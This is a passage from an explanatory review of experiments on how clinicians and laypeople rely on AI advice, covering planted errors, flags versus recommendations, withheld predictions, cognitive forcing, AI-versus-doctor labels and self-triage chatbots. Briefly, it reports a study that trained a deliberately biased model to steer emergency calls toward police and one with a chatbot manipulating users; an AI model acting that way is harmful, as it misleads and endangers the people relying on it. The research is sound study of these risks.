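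Experiments with planted errors can also overestimate how well people catch wrong advice. Festor and colleagues chose extreme doses and acknowledge that this may have inflated the share that physicians stopped. Volunteers who know that their responses to an AI are being observed may also be more alert than a tired clinician on an ordinary shift.

Making errors rarer pulls in two directions. Consider yes-or-no decisions in which a clinician is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI:

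| Per 1,000 decisions | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 300 | 10 |
| Disagreements | 380 | 206 |
| Disagreements in which the AI is wrong | 240 | 8 |

The clinician is right in most disagreements with the weaker AI and should usually keep their own decision. The better AI is right in 198 of 206 disagreements, so a clinician who cannot tell when it is wrong does best by always following it. That clinician will catch none of the AI's errors, but patients are still much better off, with 10 errors per 1,000 decisions instead of the 200 made when the clinician decides alone.

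The objection is right that an experiment with frequent errors will overstate the total harm. But clinicians would not necessarily catch a larger share of errors if errors were rare, and based on the arithmetic, they might catch a smaller share. The effectiveness of a law that relies on human oversight depends on the share they catch.

The results from the simulated ward support the same conclusion. If 1% of recommendations were unsafe and physicians behaved as they did in the experiment, they would stop about eight unsafe and 287 safe recommendations in every 1,000. Few hospitals would tolerate stopping 35 safe recommendations for each unsafe one. Physicians would probably learn to stop fewer, and some of the eight unsafe ones would then get through as well.

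These experiments don't test this argument, because none of them varied the AI's error rate while keeping the errors themselves the same. Doing so with realistic cases would take a lot of physicians' time. Those in the eye-tracking analysis averaged 5.4 minutes per patient, so at an error rate of 1%, each would need about 90 hours in the simulated ward to meet ten unsafe recommendations.

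## Experiments on how the advice is presented

Clinicians often fail to reject wrong advice, and explanations did not clearly help in Vienna or in the simulated ward. Other experiments have varied whether the software recommends an action, whether it shows every prediction, and whether clinicians see its advice before or after making their own judgment.

### Recommendations and flags

A flag such as "risk of violence" doesn't recommend an action, so the reader has to choose one and may think about the case again first. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, the experiment on mental-health emergencies, Hammaad Adam and colleagues tested whether this extra step protects people from biased advice.

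Between May and December 2021, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental-health crisis, and participants chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told them to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The man's race and religion were varied at random, so the same summary could describe a white man to one participant and a Black man to another.

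One group had no AI advice. The other four saw advice from either an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model, or a version that suggested the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training the model to be biased took only 2,000 short example sentences. Participants in these four groups read either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favoured medical help, participants in the flag groups saw no flag.

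The table gives the odds of calling the police for men from each group, relative to the odds for the comparison group. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Participants and men compared | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American vs white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim vs no religion mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American vs white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
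| Non-experts: Muslim vs no religion mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the odds ratios for the biased recommendation differ clearly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 40% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean calling them for about 51% of Black men. The odds ratio for flags is 1.12, but plausible values run from 0.76 to 1.65, so the data do not rule out an effect as large as the recommendation's.

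Flags seem to have protected people from biased advice mainly by influencing them less than recommendations did. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of calling them were 2.8 times as high as when it did not, and non-experts' odds were 3.8 times as high. The biased model's flags had no detectable effect on either group. Flags from the unbiased model also had no detectable effect on non-experts, so presenting advice as flags may have kept them from using good advice as well as bad.

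Clinicians appeared to do better. An unbiased flag raised their odds of calling the police by a factor of 1.57, while a biased one did not raise them. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it flagged so many calls. However, the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. The experiment also had no correct answer for each call, so it measured unequal treatment but not how many dangerous situations people missed by ignoring a flag.

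### Adding a recommendation when time is short

Emergency teams have little time to work out what a description of risk implies for treatment. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a display for teams treating badly injured children. In an initial survey, 17 of 19 physicians wanted the display to name the recommended treatments. One physician said in an interview that "medium risk" would leave them wondering whether the treatment was recommended.

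The experiment had 35 participants from six American health systems, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians. Each listened to 12 case reports, each lasting about a minute and a half, and had until 30 seconds after the report ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. Three cases came with no AI support. In three others, a display listed the findings during the report and marked the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk prediction and a recommendation at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

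With the recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no support. With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive, so these results don't show that the recommendation helped more than information alone.

The timing of the answers gives another reason for doubt. In a third of the decisions for which the software had a recommendation ready, participants answered and moved on before it appeared. The two displays worked identically until that moment, yet the final answers participants chose while the report was still playing were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% of the time with information alone. Part of this gap arises because the early answers exclude mistakes that participants later corrected. But participants switched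 from a wrong answer to a right one only 15 times after a correct recommendation, too few to explain the whole gap. Chance or an uneven mix of cases may explain the rest.

Wrong recommendations did little visible harm. They appeared in time to affect 71 decisions, and participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only two of these. Most participants had already made up their minds when the recommendation arrived, which limited its harm as well as its benefit. An earlier recommendation would have more influence but would be based on less information about the patient.

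Clinicians may find a recommendation harder to ignore on a real team than in an experiment. Twelve participants said they had disregarded the recommendations, but some worried that overriding one in practice could lead to distrust within the team or legal trouble. One surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting an AI during a real emergency because the resident assumed its developers had trained it on the best standard.

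### Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong

Software can also hide its doubtful predictions, which developers call selective prediction. They usually evaluate it by assuming that clinicians who see no prediction will decide as they would without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

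Each clinician treated nine patients in written cases drawn from real people in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or in combination. Each condition has its own treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. They handled the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a working model scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores.

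The researchers, not the model, chose which predictions to withhold. They knew the patients' diagnoses and selected 28 predictions, about 90% of which were wrong. A working system would have to rely on its own uncertainty without the diagnosis, so it would probably withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians respond when the choice of what to withhold is nearly ideal.

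For the conditions with these unreliable predictions, the results were:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. In triage, the equivalent of extra missed treatment would be more patients waiting at too low an urgency level.

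Clinicians may have taken the missing score as reassurance because, with other software, the absence of an alert often does mean that the risk is lower. Suppose that 10% of patients on a ward deteriorate, and an alarm sounds for 80% of them and for 10% of the others. If the alarm stays off, a patient's risk of deteriorating falls from 10% to about 2.4%. The message "The model defers to you" doesn't indicate a lower risk, since the hidden score could have been high or low. Clinicians had to confirm that they understood this before they could continue, but some may still have treated a missing score as a low one.

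Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible scores come to mind more easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, heart failure may seem to explain the whole illness, although the patient could have both.

Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may teach clinicians what a deferral means. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers had not designed the study to compare these groups.

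There are two reasons for caution about the main result. First, the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance was the accuracy of diagnoses, not treatments. Diagnostic accuracy recovered almost completely when they withheld the predictions (62%, compared with 63% without AI), and the rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant. Second, clinicians always worked without AI first, so tiredness could have affected the later cases. Tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in those cases clinicians did not miss more treatments for conditions that the model usually predicted correctly.

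### A second model that decides what to hide

In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) used one model to predict at triage whether a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours or die during the visit. Because a hospital cannot check predictions against diagnoses not yet made, they trained a second model to estimate which of the first model's predictions were probably wrong or highly uncertain. They tried this on records of about 60,000 emergency visits to one American hospital and 394,000 to another.

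The study used a simulated clinician instead of real ones. The Emergency Severity Index level in each record served as the clinician's first judgment, and a set of rules determined the response to the AI. The clinician always accepted a warning about a patient who was elderly, took many medicines, had several chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted 20% of warnings about other patients. Under the rules, the clinician could never lower a patient's urgency.

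Hiding some of the AI's predictions helped when the AI performed worse than the humans, but withheld useful advice when it performed better. For triage at the first hospital, the AUC was 0.77 for the recorded triage levels and 0.87 for the AI alone. The simulated clinicians reached 0.80 when they saw every prediction, but at most 0.78 when the second model hid some. For predicting which patients would return within 30 days of leaving the department, the AUC was 0.91 for the human decisions and 0.81 for the AI. Showing every prediction lowered the combined AUC to 0.81, while hiding the poor ones kept it at about 0.91.

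The simulation could not reproduce the problem that Jabbour and colleagues found, because it assumed that clinicians keep their first judgment when a prediction is hidden. The experiment with real clinicians called that assumption into question. The simulation's rules also only ever raised urgency, so hiding a prediction could not cause under-triage. Brown and colleagues present their method as a way to screen designs before an expensive trial. They also warn that clinicians who learn that the software hides its probable mistakes may trust the predictions it does show even more.

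### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think about it before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. With AI, a common version has people make a decision before they see the advice. According to *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), withholding the recommendation makes people weigh the options themselves. It also gives them their own answer to compare with the AI's, as the physicians in the simulated ward had when they rejected overdoses.

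Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forcing designs with two that only explained the AI's advice. With the forcing designs, the 199 participants relied less on wrong advice, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing also made people follow correct advice less often.

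Whether forcing improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. Suppose people normally accept the AI's answer in 80% of the disagreements in which it is right and 60% of those in which it is wrong, and forcing lowers these rates to 65% and 35%. Forcing then improves accuracy only if the AI is right in fewer than 62.5% of disagreements. The 99%-accurate AI in the earlier example was right in 96% of them, so forcing would prevent about one mistake per 100 disagreements and cause about 14. It might still be worthwhile if the prevented mistake were a missed emergency and the 14 were needless upgrades.

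In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) varied when 70 American physicians saw advice from a customised version of GPT-4 as they worked through written diagnostic cases. Some saw the AI's analysis before answering, while others answered first and could revise after seeing it. In both groups, the software also summarised where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

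| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. This counts against forcing, but the AI was usually better than the physicians, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice. The trial therefore shows that forcing can lower scores when the advice is good, but it doesn't show how well forcing protects against bad advice. The scores without AI also come from the first answers of physicians who later revised them, so part of that group's 7-point gain may come from looking at each case twice.

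Physicians who followed the instructions took 92 seconds longer per case when they answered before seeing the advice, an increase of about 15% over the ten and a half minutes they otherwise took. When physicians who hadn't followed the instructions were included, the difference was 57 seconds and could be due to chance. If the same 15% applied to a four-minute triage assessment, it would add about 35 seconds per patient, or half an hour over 50 patients. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which non-experts under time pressure answered faster when the advice came first and were about as accurate.

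A physician who answers first can also influence the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one group of physicians entered their answers before the AI gave its supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% of the time when the AI did. Some of the agreement may therefore have come from the AI repeating the physician's view. To get an independent second opinion, a hospital would have to withhold the clinician's answer from the AI until the AI had produced its own.

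More thinking does not guarantee better answers. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports an experiment without AI in which some physicians did an exercise meant to correct biased reasoning about a simulated patient. These physicians believed the exercise worked, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

### Marking the advice that needs checking

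Forcing requires the same effort for every patient, whereas a warning signal could direct effort to the cases where the advice is doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. The intervention combined information about ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models.

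Physicians who saw a traffic light and a general accuracy figure alongside the recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations. The range of plausible values is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues. The light may also work less well for naturally occurring errors. Other models can probably detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted, but they may share the mistakes a model makes on its own, and the light would then be green for wrong advice.

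Warnings that ask little of the user have shown some promise in other experiments. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a manipulative chatbot. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced how often they followed its suggestions from 72% to 54%, and also making them write a response had no detectable further benefit. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to acquire an AI's bias. But as with Skitka's students, a warning about bad advice may make people doubt what the screen shows without prompting them to look for what it omits.

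### Which error each design trades for another

| Design | Error it may reduce | Error or cost it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Flag instead of a recommendation | Following biased advice | Ignoring sound advice |
| Recommendation added to information | Misjudging which treatment is needed | Following a wrong recommendation, especially if it comes early |
| Withholding predictions likely to be wrong | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
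| Second model that hides poor predictions | Following an AI that is worse than the clinician (simulated only) | Losing good advice from an AI that is better (simulated only) |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice, and taking longer |
| Traffic light on each recommendation | Accepting advice marked as doubtful | Accepting wrong advice marked green (not measured) |

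## Experiments that label the same advice as coming from AI or from a doctor

Clinicians who use decision support usually know that the advice comes from software. To test whether knowing this changes their decisions (the label effect), researchers randomly label identical advice as coming from AI or from a doctor. These experiments don't need a working AI, and most of those described here did not use one.

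It can be reasonable to respond differently to the same advice depending on its label. Suppose someone estimates a patient's chance of survival at 60%, with a typical error of 10 points, and then sees advice of 80%. If the advice comes from a doctor whose estimates also have a typical error of 10 points, independent of the reader's, the best revised estimate is 70%, halfway between the two. If it comes from an AI with a typical error of only 5 points, the advice should get a weight of 0.8, and the best revised estimate is 76%. Someone who believes that AI is more accurate should therefore move further toward its advice, and is mistaken to do so only if that belief is wrong.

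The word "AI" may also suggest novelty, impartiality or coldness. Random assignment shows that the label changed people's responses, but not which of these associations caused the change. Researchers can partly control for beliefs about accuracy by telling participants that the AI and the doctor have been equally accurate.

### A survival prediction from an AI or from a doctor

In 2022, Narayanan and colleagues ran a second kidney experiment, in which they attributed the predicted chance of survival to either an AI or a doctor. The prediction influenced the online workers' choices between patients more when it was labelled as coming from the AI. The researchers suggest that people may trust AI predictions more than a doctor's.

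The paper uses ΔP to measure how much the prediction influenced workers' preferences, and compares the two labels by subtracting one ΔP from the other. ΔP was higher with the AI label by 0.072 among men and 0.080 among women, so the overall difference was probably about 0.075. ΔP itself was 0.276 among liberal workers and 0.407 among conservative ones. The prediction therefore seems to have influenced workers several times as much as its label did.

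The advantage was 0.122 among workers under 40 and 0.027 among those over 40. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that younger workers account for most of the overall difference, but they do not treat age as its cause. They could randomly assign the label but not the workers' ages, and younger workers may also differ in education or in how often they use AI. They also split the sample by gender and politics, and the largest of several such differences is probably partly due to chance.

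The other facts about the patients, such as waiting time, lost more influence under the AI label than under the doctor label, perhaps because workers saw the AI's prediction as a summary of those facts. That would make some sense if they imagined that the AI had calculated its prediction from the listed facts, while the doctor had also met the patient.

However, waiting time can lose influence even if people value it as much as before. Suppose a worker gives a patient one point for a longer wait, and the chance of choosing that patient depends on the difference in points between the two patients. The survival prediction favors the other patient, by two points if it comes from a doctor and by three if it comes from an AI. Under a standard model of choice (the logistic), the results would be:

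| Source of the prediction | Chance of choosing the patient without the longer wait | Chance with the longer wait | Effect of the longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| AI | 5% | 12% | 7 points |

The longer wait has half the effect under the AI label, although it is worth one point in both cases. This is because the worker gives the AI's prediction more weight, which makes it harder for anything else to change the outcome. Comparing patients with equal predictions would avoid this problem, because neither patient would have an advantage from the prediction. If waiting time still had less effect under the AI label, that would be better evidence that people treat the AI's figure as a summary.

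### An assessment of the participant's own values

An earlier kidney experiment found the opposite. In 2020, Chan and colleagues gave people random assessments of their moral priorities. In the last of their three studies, they told some of the 369 online workers that an AI had assessed them, and others that the assessment came from a test made by "expert psychologists". A control group received no assessment.

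Everyone then made 20 choices between two patients. One patient would live longer with the kidney, and the other had more children to support. The table shows how often participants chose the patient who would live longer:

| Assessment | From an AI | From expert psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| "You care more about life expectancy" | 45% | 60% |
| "You care more about dependents" | 42% | 42% |

The control group chose that patient 40% of the time. The assessment about life expectancy raised that figure by 20 percentage points when it was labeled as coming from psychologists and by 5 when it was labeled as coming from AI, though the 5-point rise could be due to chance. The difference between the two labels was statistically significant. The assessment about dependents had no detectable effect under either label, so it provides little evidence about whether the label matters.

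The size of the difference is uncertain. In the previous study, the control group chose the longer-lived patient 45% of the time, the same rate as people in this study who had read the AI's assessment about life expectancy. That previous study also found a larger effect of the AI's assessment, about 11 points, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. In the first of the three studies, participants made ten choices before they read the assessment, and it had no detectable effect on their later choices, possibly because they had already settled on a rule.

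The two versions also differed in more than the source. Chan and colleagues point out that the word "expert" may have made the psychologists more credible, since it wasn't applied to the AI. Psychologists also seem a natural authority on what a person cares about, an advantage a doctor might not have had.

After the assessment, some participants also learned that their answers would train an AI, while others learned that expert psychologists would use them to develop a test. People may try harder to appear consistent when they expect a psychologist to study their answers. If so, part of the 15-point difference came from who participants thought would study their answers rather than from the source of the assessment.

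The researchers also excluded 59 people who could not correctly recall the assessment or its source. This ensured that the remaining participants had noticed the label, but it removed people after random assignment. If one label was easier to remember than the other, the remaining groups may have differed in attentiveness.

### Physicians with the same advice under two names

*Do as AI say* made the sources more comparable by describing both as having "a performance record (regarding diagnostic sensitivity and specificity) on par with experts". The 2021 experiment involved 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, all working in the United States or Canada. They read eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. The label attributed the advice to either "CHEST-AI", a well-trained AI model, or "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist.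 Human experts had in fact prepared all the advice, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

Each physician saw only one of the two names because the researchers feared that people who saw both would adjust their ratings to match their general opinion of AI.

Radiologists rated the advice about half a point higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as coming from Dr. Johnson rather than AI. They rated correct advice about one point higher than incorrect advice, so the label had about half as much effect as whether the advice was correct. The less specialised physicians rated advice labelled as Dr. Johnson's 0.22 points higher, but this difference could be due to chance.

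The gap between the two groups' label effects, 0.53 and 0.22 points, could easily be due to chance. The results therefore don't establish that experts are more averse to AI, even though only one of the two effects was statistically significant.

The rating averaged answers to four questions. Two were about the findings, and the other two were about how much the physician trusted the source and whether they would consult it in future. A radiologist who thought the AI's diagnosis was as good as a colleague's might still prefer to consult the colleague, who can answer questions. The lower ratings may therefore partly reflect what physicians thought of the source rather than of the advice.

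The label made no detectable difference to how often physicians gave the right diagnosis, but whether the advice was correct mattered much more. Radiologists performed 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 38% better. More than a quarter of the radiologists and about 42% of the others gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong. Physicians were less confident when they got a diagnosis wrong, but they often followed the advice anyway.

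These results do not rule out a moderate label effect, since the physicians' odds of a correct diagnosis could plausibly have been twice as high under one label as under the other. But the radiologists' lower opinion of the AI did not clearly protect them from its mistakes. A hospital could easily be wrong to assume that radiologists who express scepticism about AI in a survey will catch its errors.

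### A follow-up with only correct advice

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) again gave radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist, but this time all the advice was correct. They also varied whether the X-ray had a mark showing where the problem was. They analysed six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal and a technical fault removed the marks from another.

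Physicians were more accurate overall with the AI label. The improvement was about 4% for the less specialised physicians and 3% for the radiologists, and neither result was statistically significant when the researchers analysed the groups separately. Figures from the paper's combined model show how the label and the marks worked together. The table gives the odds of a correct diagnosis relative to those with unmarked advice from a human:

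| | Human radiologist | AI |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray without a mark | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| X-ray with a mark | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The AI label roughly doubled the odds when there was no mark, but raised them by only about 20% when there was one. People may care less about the source when they can see what the advice refers to, but the difference between the two label effects could be due to chance.

Since all the advice was right, physicians could score higher just by agreeing more often. The experiment therefore shows that the AI label may increase reliance, but not that it helps physicians judge advice. Suppose the label makes them accept an extra 4% of all suggestions, right or wrong. If the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, they would gain 3.6 correct diagnoses and lose 0.4. If it is right in only 40, they would gain 1.6 and lose 2.4.

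The paper's detailed results do not support its abstract's claim that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice. The AI label lowered the average rating by 0.04 points among the less specialised physicians and raised it by 0.02 among radiologists, and both differences could easily be due to chance. However, radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their own diagnosis when the advice was labelled as coming from AI.

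The later experiment did not reproduce the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice from the 2021 experiment. Gaube and colleagues found that differences between the two samples in attitudes to AI or self-reported knowledge of it did not explain the change. They suggest that the wrong advice in the earlier experiment may have mattered, because a radiologist who notices an AI's mistake may become less willing to trust its other suggestions but forgive a colleague for the same mistake.

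The 2021 data could help test this, because each physician saw the cases in random order. If mistakes caused the lower ratings, radiologists should have rated the two sources about equally until they saw a wrong suggestion. If they rated the AI lower from the first case, they probably held that opinion before the study.

### What people say about AI in transplantation

Researchers have used surveys and interviews to ask people directly whether they would accept AI. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* is a pilot survey of 172 laypeople in the UK, conducted through an online panel. About 69% found the use of AI in liver allocation acceptable. Respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than people, but worried that it might miss important nuances and dehumanise healthcare. They valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency in a decision-maker more than empathy or understandable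 reasoning.

*Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues, 2026) reports 36 telephone interviews with kidney transplant patients in Germany. A relative or other supporter joined 21 of the interviews. On final treatment decisions, participants in 30 interviews trusted their physician more than the AI, and those in the other six had mixed views. In 29 interviews, participants worried that care would lose its "human touch".

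The two groups were considering different situations. The British respondents were judging a system that would choose among strangers, where impartiality is an obvious virtue. The German participants were talking about their own follow-up care, in which the study's software would predict their risk of losing the transplanted kidney within 360 days. Of the 36 patients, 26 had received their transplant more than ten years earlier, and many had probably come to depend on a relationship with a transplant team.

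People who trust a physician with the final decision may also want the physician to use AI. A 71-year-old patient, asked about AI making medical decisions, answered, "Yes, together with the doctor, yes—on its own, no". In 22 interviews, participants wanted the software to be part of treatment discussions with their doctor. Keswani and colleagues heard a similar mix of interest and caution from members of the American public.

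A label experiment measures only how far people move toward a particular piece of advice. A patient could prefer a doctor to make the decision and still take a 30% risk of kidney loss more seriously if an AI had calculated it. Neither the survey nor the interviews tested this. In 31 of the German interviews, participants said they knew too little about the software, so some were probably reacting to AI in general. Sassi and colleagues also caution that participants may have given answers they thought the interviewer wanted.

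People's stated attitudes still matter in transplantation because the public supplies many of the organs. In the liver survey, 73% said that using AI in allocation would not make them less likely to donate, which leaves up to 27% who might be less likely to or were unsure. If even a small share of them declined to donate, the lost organs could offset some of the benefit of a better allocation system. But people often don't act as they say they will, and an online panel of 172 is too small to estimate the loss.

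### What could explain the different results

| Experiment | Advice | Human source | Response to the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney choices, 2020 | Assessment of the participant's values | Expert psychologists | Followed less, for life expectancy only |
| X-rays, 2021 | Diagnosis, right in six of eight cases | Radiologist | No clear change in diagnoses, but radiologists rated it lower |
| Kidney choices, 2022 | Chance of survival | Doctor | Followed more |
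| X-rays, 2023 | Diagnosis, always right | Radiologist | Followed more overall, with similar ratings |

People may prefer a machine for calculating probabilities and a person for questions about values. The two kidney experiments fit this idea, since one gave participants a survival percentage and the other a description of their own moral priorities. But the experiments also named different human sources, and only the 2020 experiment called them experts. They also differed in whether the advice was about the patient or the participant, so the results cannot isolate the effect of moral content.

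Narayanan and colleagues found in their 2023 experiment that an AI's recommendations could influence who people thought should receive a kidney, so people do not simply dismiss an AI on moral questions. But no group in that experiment received recommendations from a doctor, so it can't show whether a doctor would have influenced them more. A better test would use the same pairs of patients throughout and show either a survival prediction or a recommendation, each attributed to either an AI or a doctor. If the distinction between calculation and values is right, the AI label should make the prediction more influential and the recommendation less influential.

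Expertise is a weaker explanation. *Do as AI say* cites earlier work in which experts did not show the usual preference for algorithmic advice in their own field. A radiologist can judge an X-ray directly and so has less need to consider the source of the advice, while an online worker has no independent way to estimate a kidney patient's survival. However, the 2021 experiment did not clearly show that radiologists and other physicians respond differently to the label, and in the 2023 experiment the label's effect on accuracy was about the same size in both groups.

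There is stronger evidence that ratings are a poor guide to behaviour. In the 2021 study, radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI but did not clearly follow it less. In the 2023 study, physicians rated the advice similarly under both labels but were more often right when it was labelled as AI. The physicians in Vienna showed a similar mismatch between trust and reliance. A study that measures only ratings could therefore find a label effect that does not affect patients, or miss one that does.

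Alternatively, people may follow whichever source they think knows more about the question. This would explain why psychologists had more influence on people's view of their own values, and why the label had no clear effect on diagnoses when the researchers gave an AI and a radiologist equal records. But such explanations are easy to invent once the results are known. Researchers could test this one by asking participants beforehand how accurate they expect each source to be. If it is right, the label should have little or no effect on people who expect equal accuracy.

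Beliefs about AI have probably changed since these experiments. All four almost certainly took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when many people had never knowingly asked an AI a medical question. People who have since used one may trust AI more because it was helpful, or less because they noticed made-up answers. The label effects found in 2020 to 2023 may therefore differ now in size or even direction.

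## Studies of laypeople judging their own urgency with AI

A person who wakes up with chest pain has to decide whether to wait, make an appointment or go to an emergency department, a decision researchers call self-triage. Some people first consult a symptom checker, which asks a set series of questions, and others describe the problem to a chatbot in their own words. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

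Studies of self-triage can measure how accurate a tool is on written cases, how accurate a person is after using the tool, or what that person then does. Most studies measure only the tool's accuracy, which is the easiest to measure.

### The tool alone

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January and published the results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with measurements such as blood tests and one with only symptoms and medical history. The researchers ran each version 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, and collected 960 responses. The tool had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within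 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of cases that people could have monitored at home. The emergency figure is less reliable than it seems because it comes from 64 responses about two illnesses. The tool under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the tool recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, the under-triage rate was 17%. One reviewer also pointed out that the variations had little effect on the answers, so the 960 responses were not 960 independent tests.

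Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned the form of the test. The original prompt demanded one of four letters and told the tool to choose even if it would normally ask questions first. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. On the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes, the results were:

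| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter only | 21% |

All the answers in the 50% told the patient to get seen the same day. They counted as under-triage because the scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much the format changed the models' advice and how much it changed only the score. They also withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that letting people write naturally generally rescues the models' performance.

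The retest does not refute the original findings about ChatGPT Health, which the researchers could not use in their region. In the asthma vignette with measurements, the blood gas and breathing results point to impending respiratory failure. With the original prompt, the six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health had done so in 3 of 16 in the original study. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team disagreed that the patient had to go at once, but three physicians had agreed on that level of urgency for the original study.

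*Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association, a design meant to make its advice easier to audit. The chatbot picks the chart that fits the complaint, asks its yes-or-no questions and interprets the replies until it reaches a recommendation. In tests using complaints and replies written by language models, it picked the right chart for 84.7% of 2,000 opening complaints and handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably. When Nature Health published the study in April 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported tests on more than 30,000 simulated patient interactions, but according to the preprint these were single replies rather than whole conversations.

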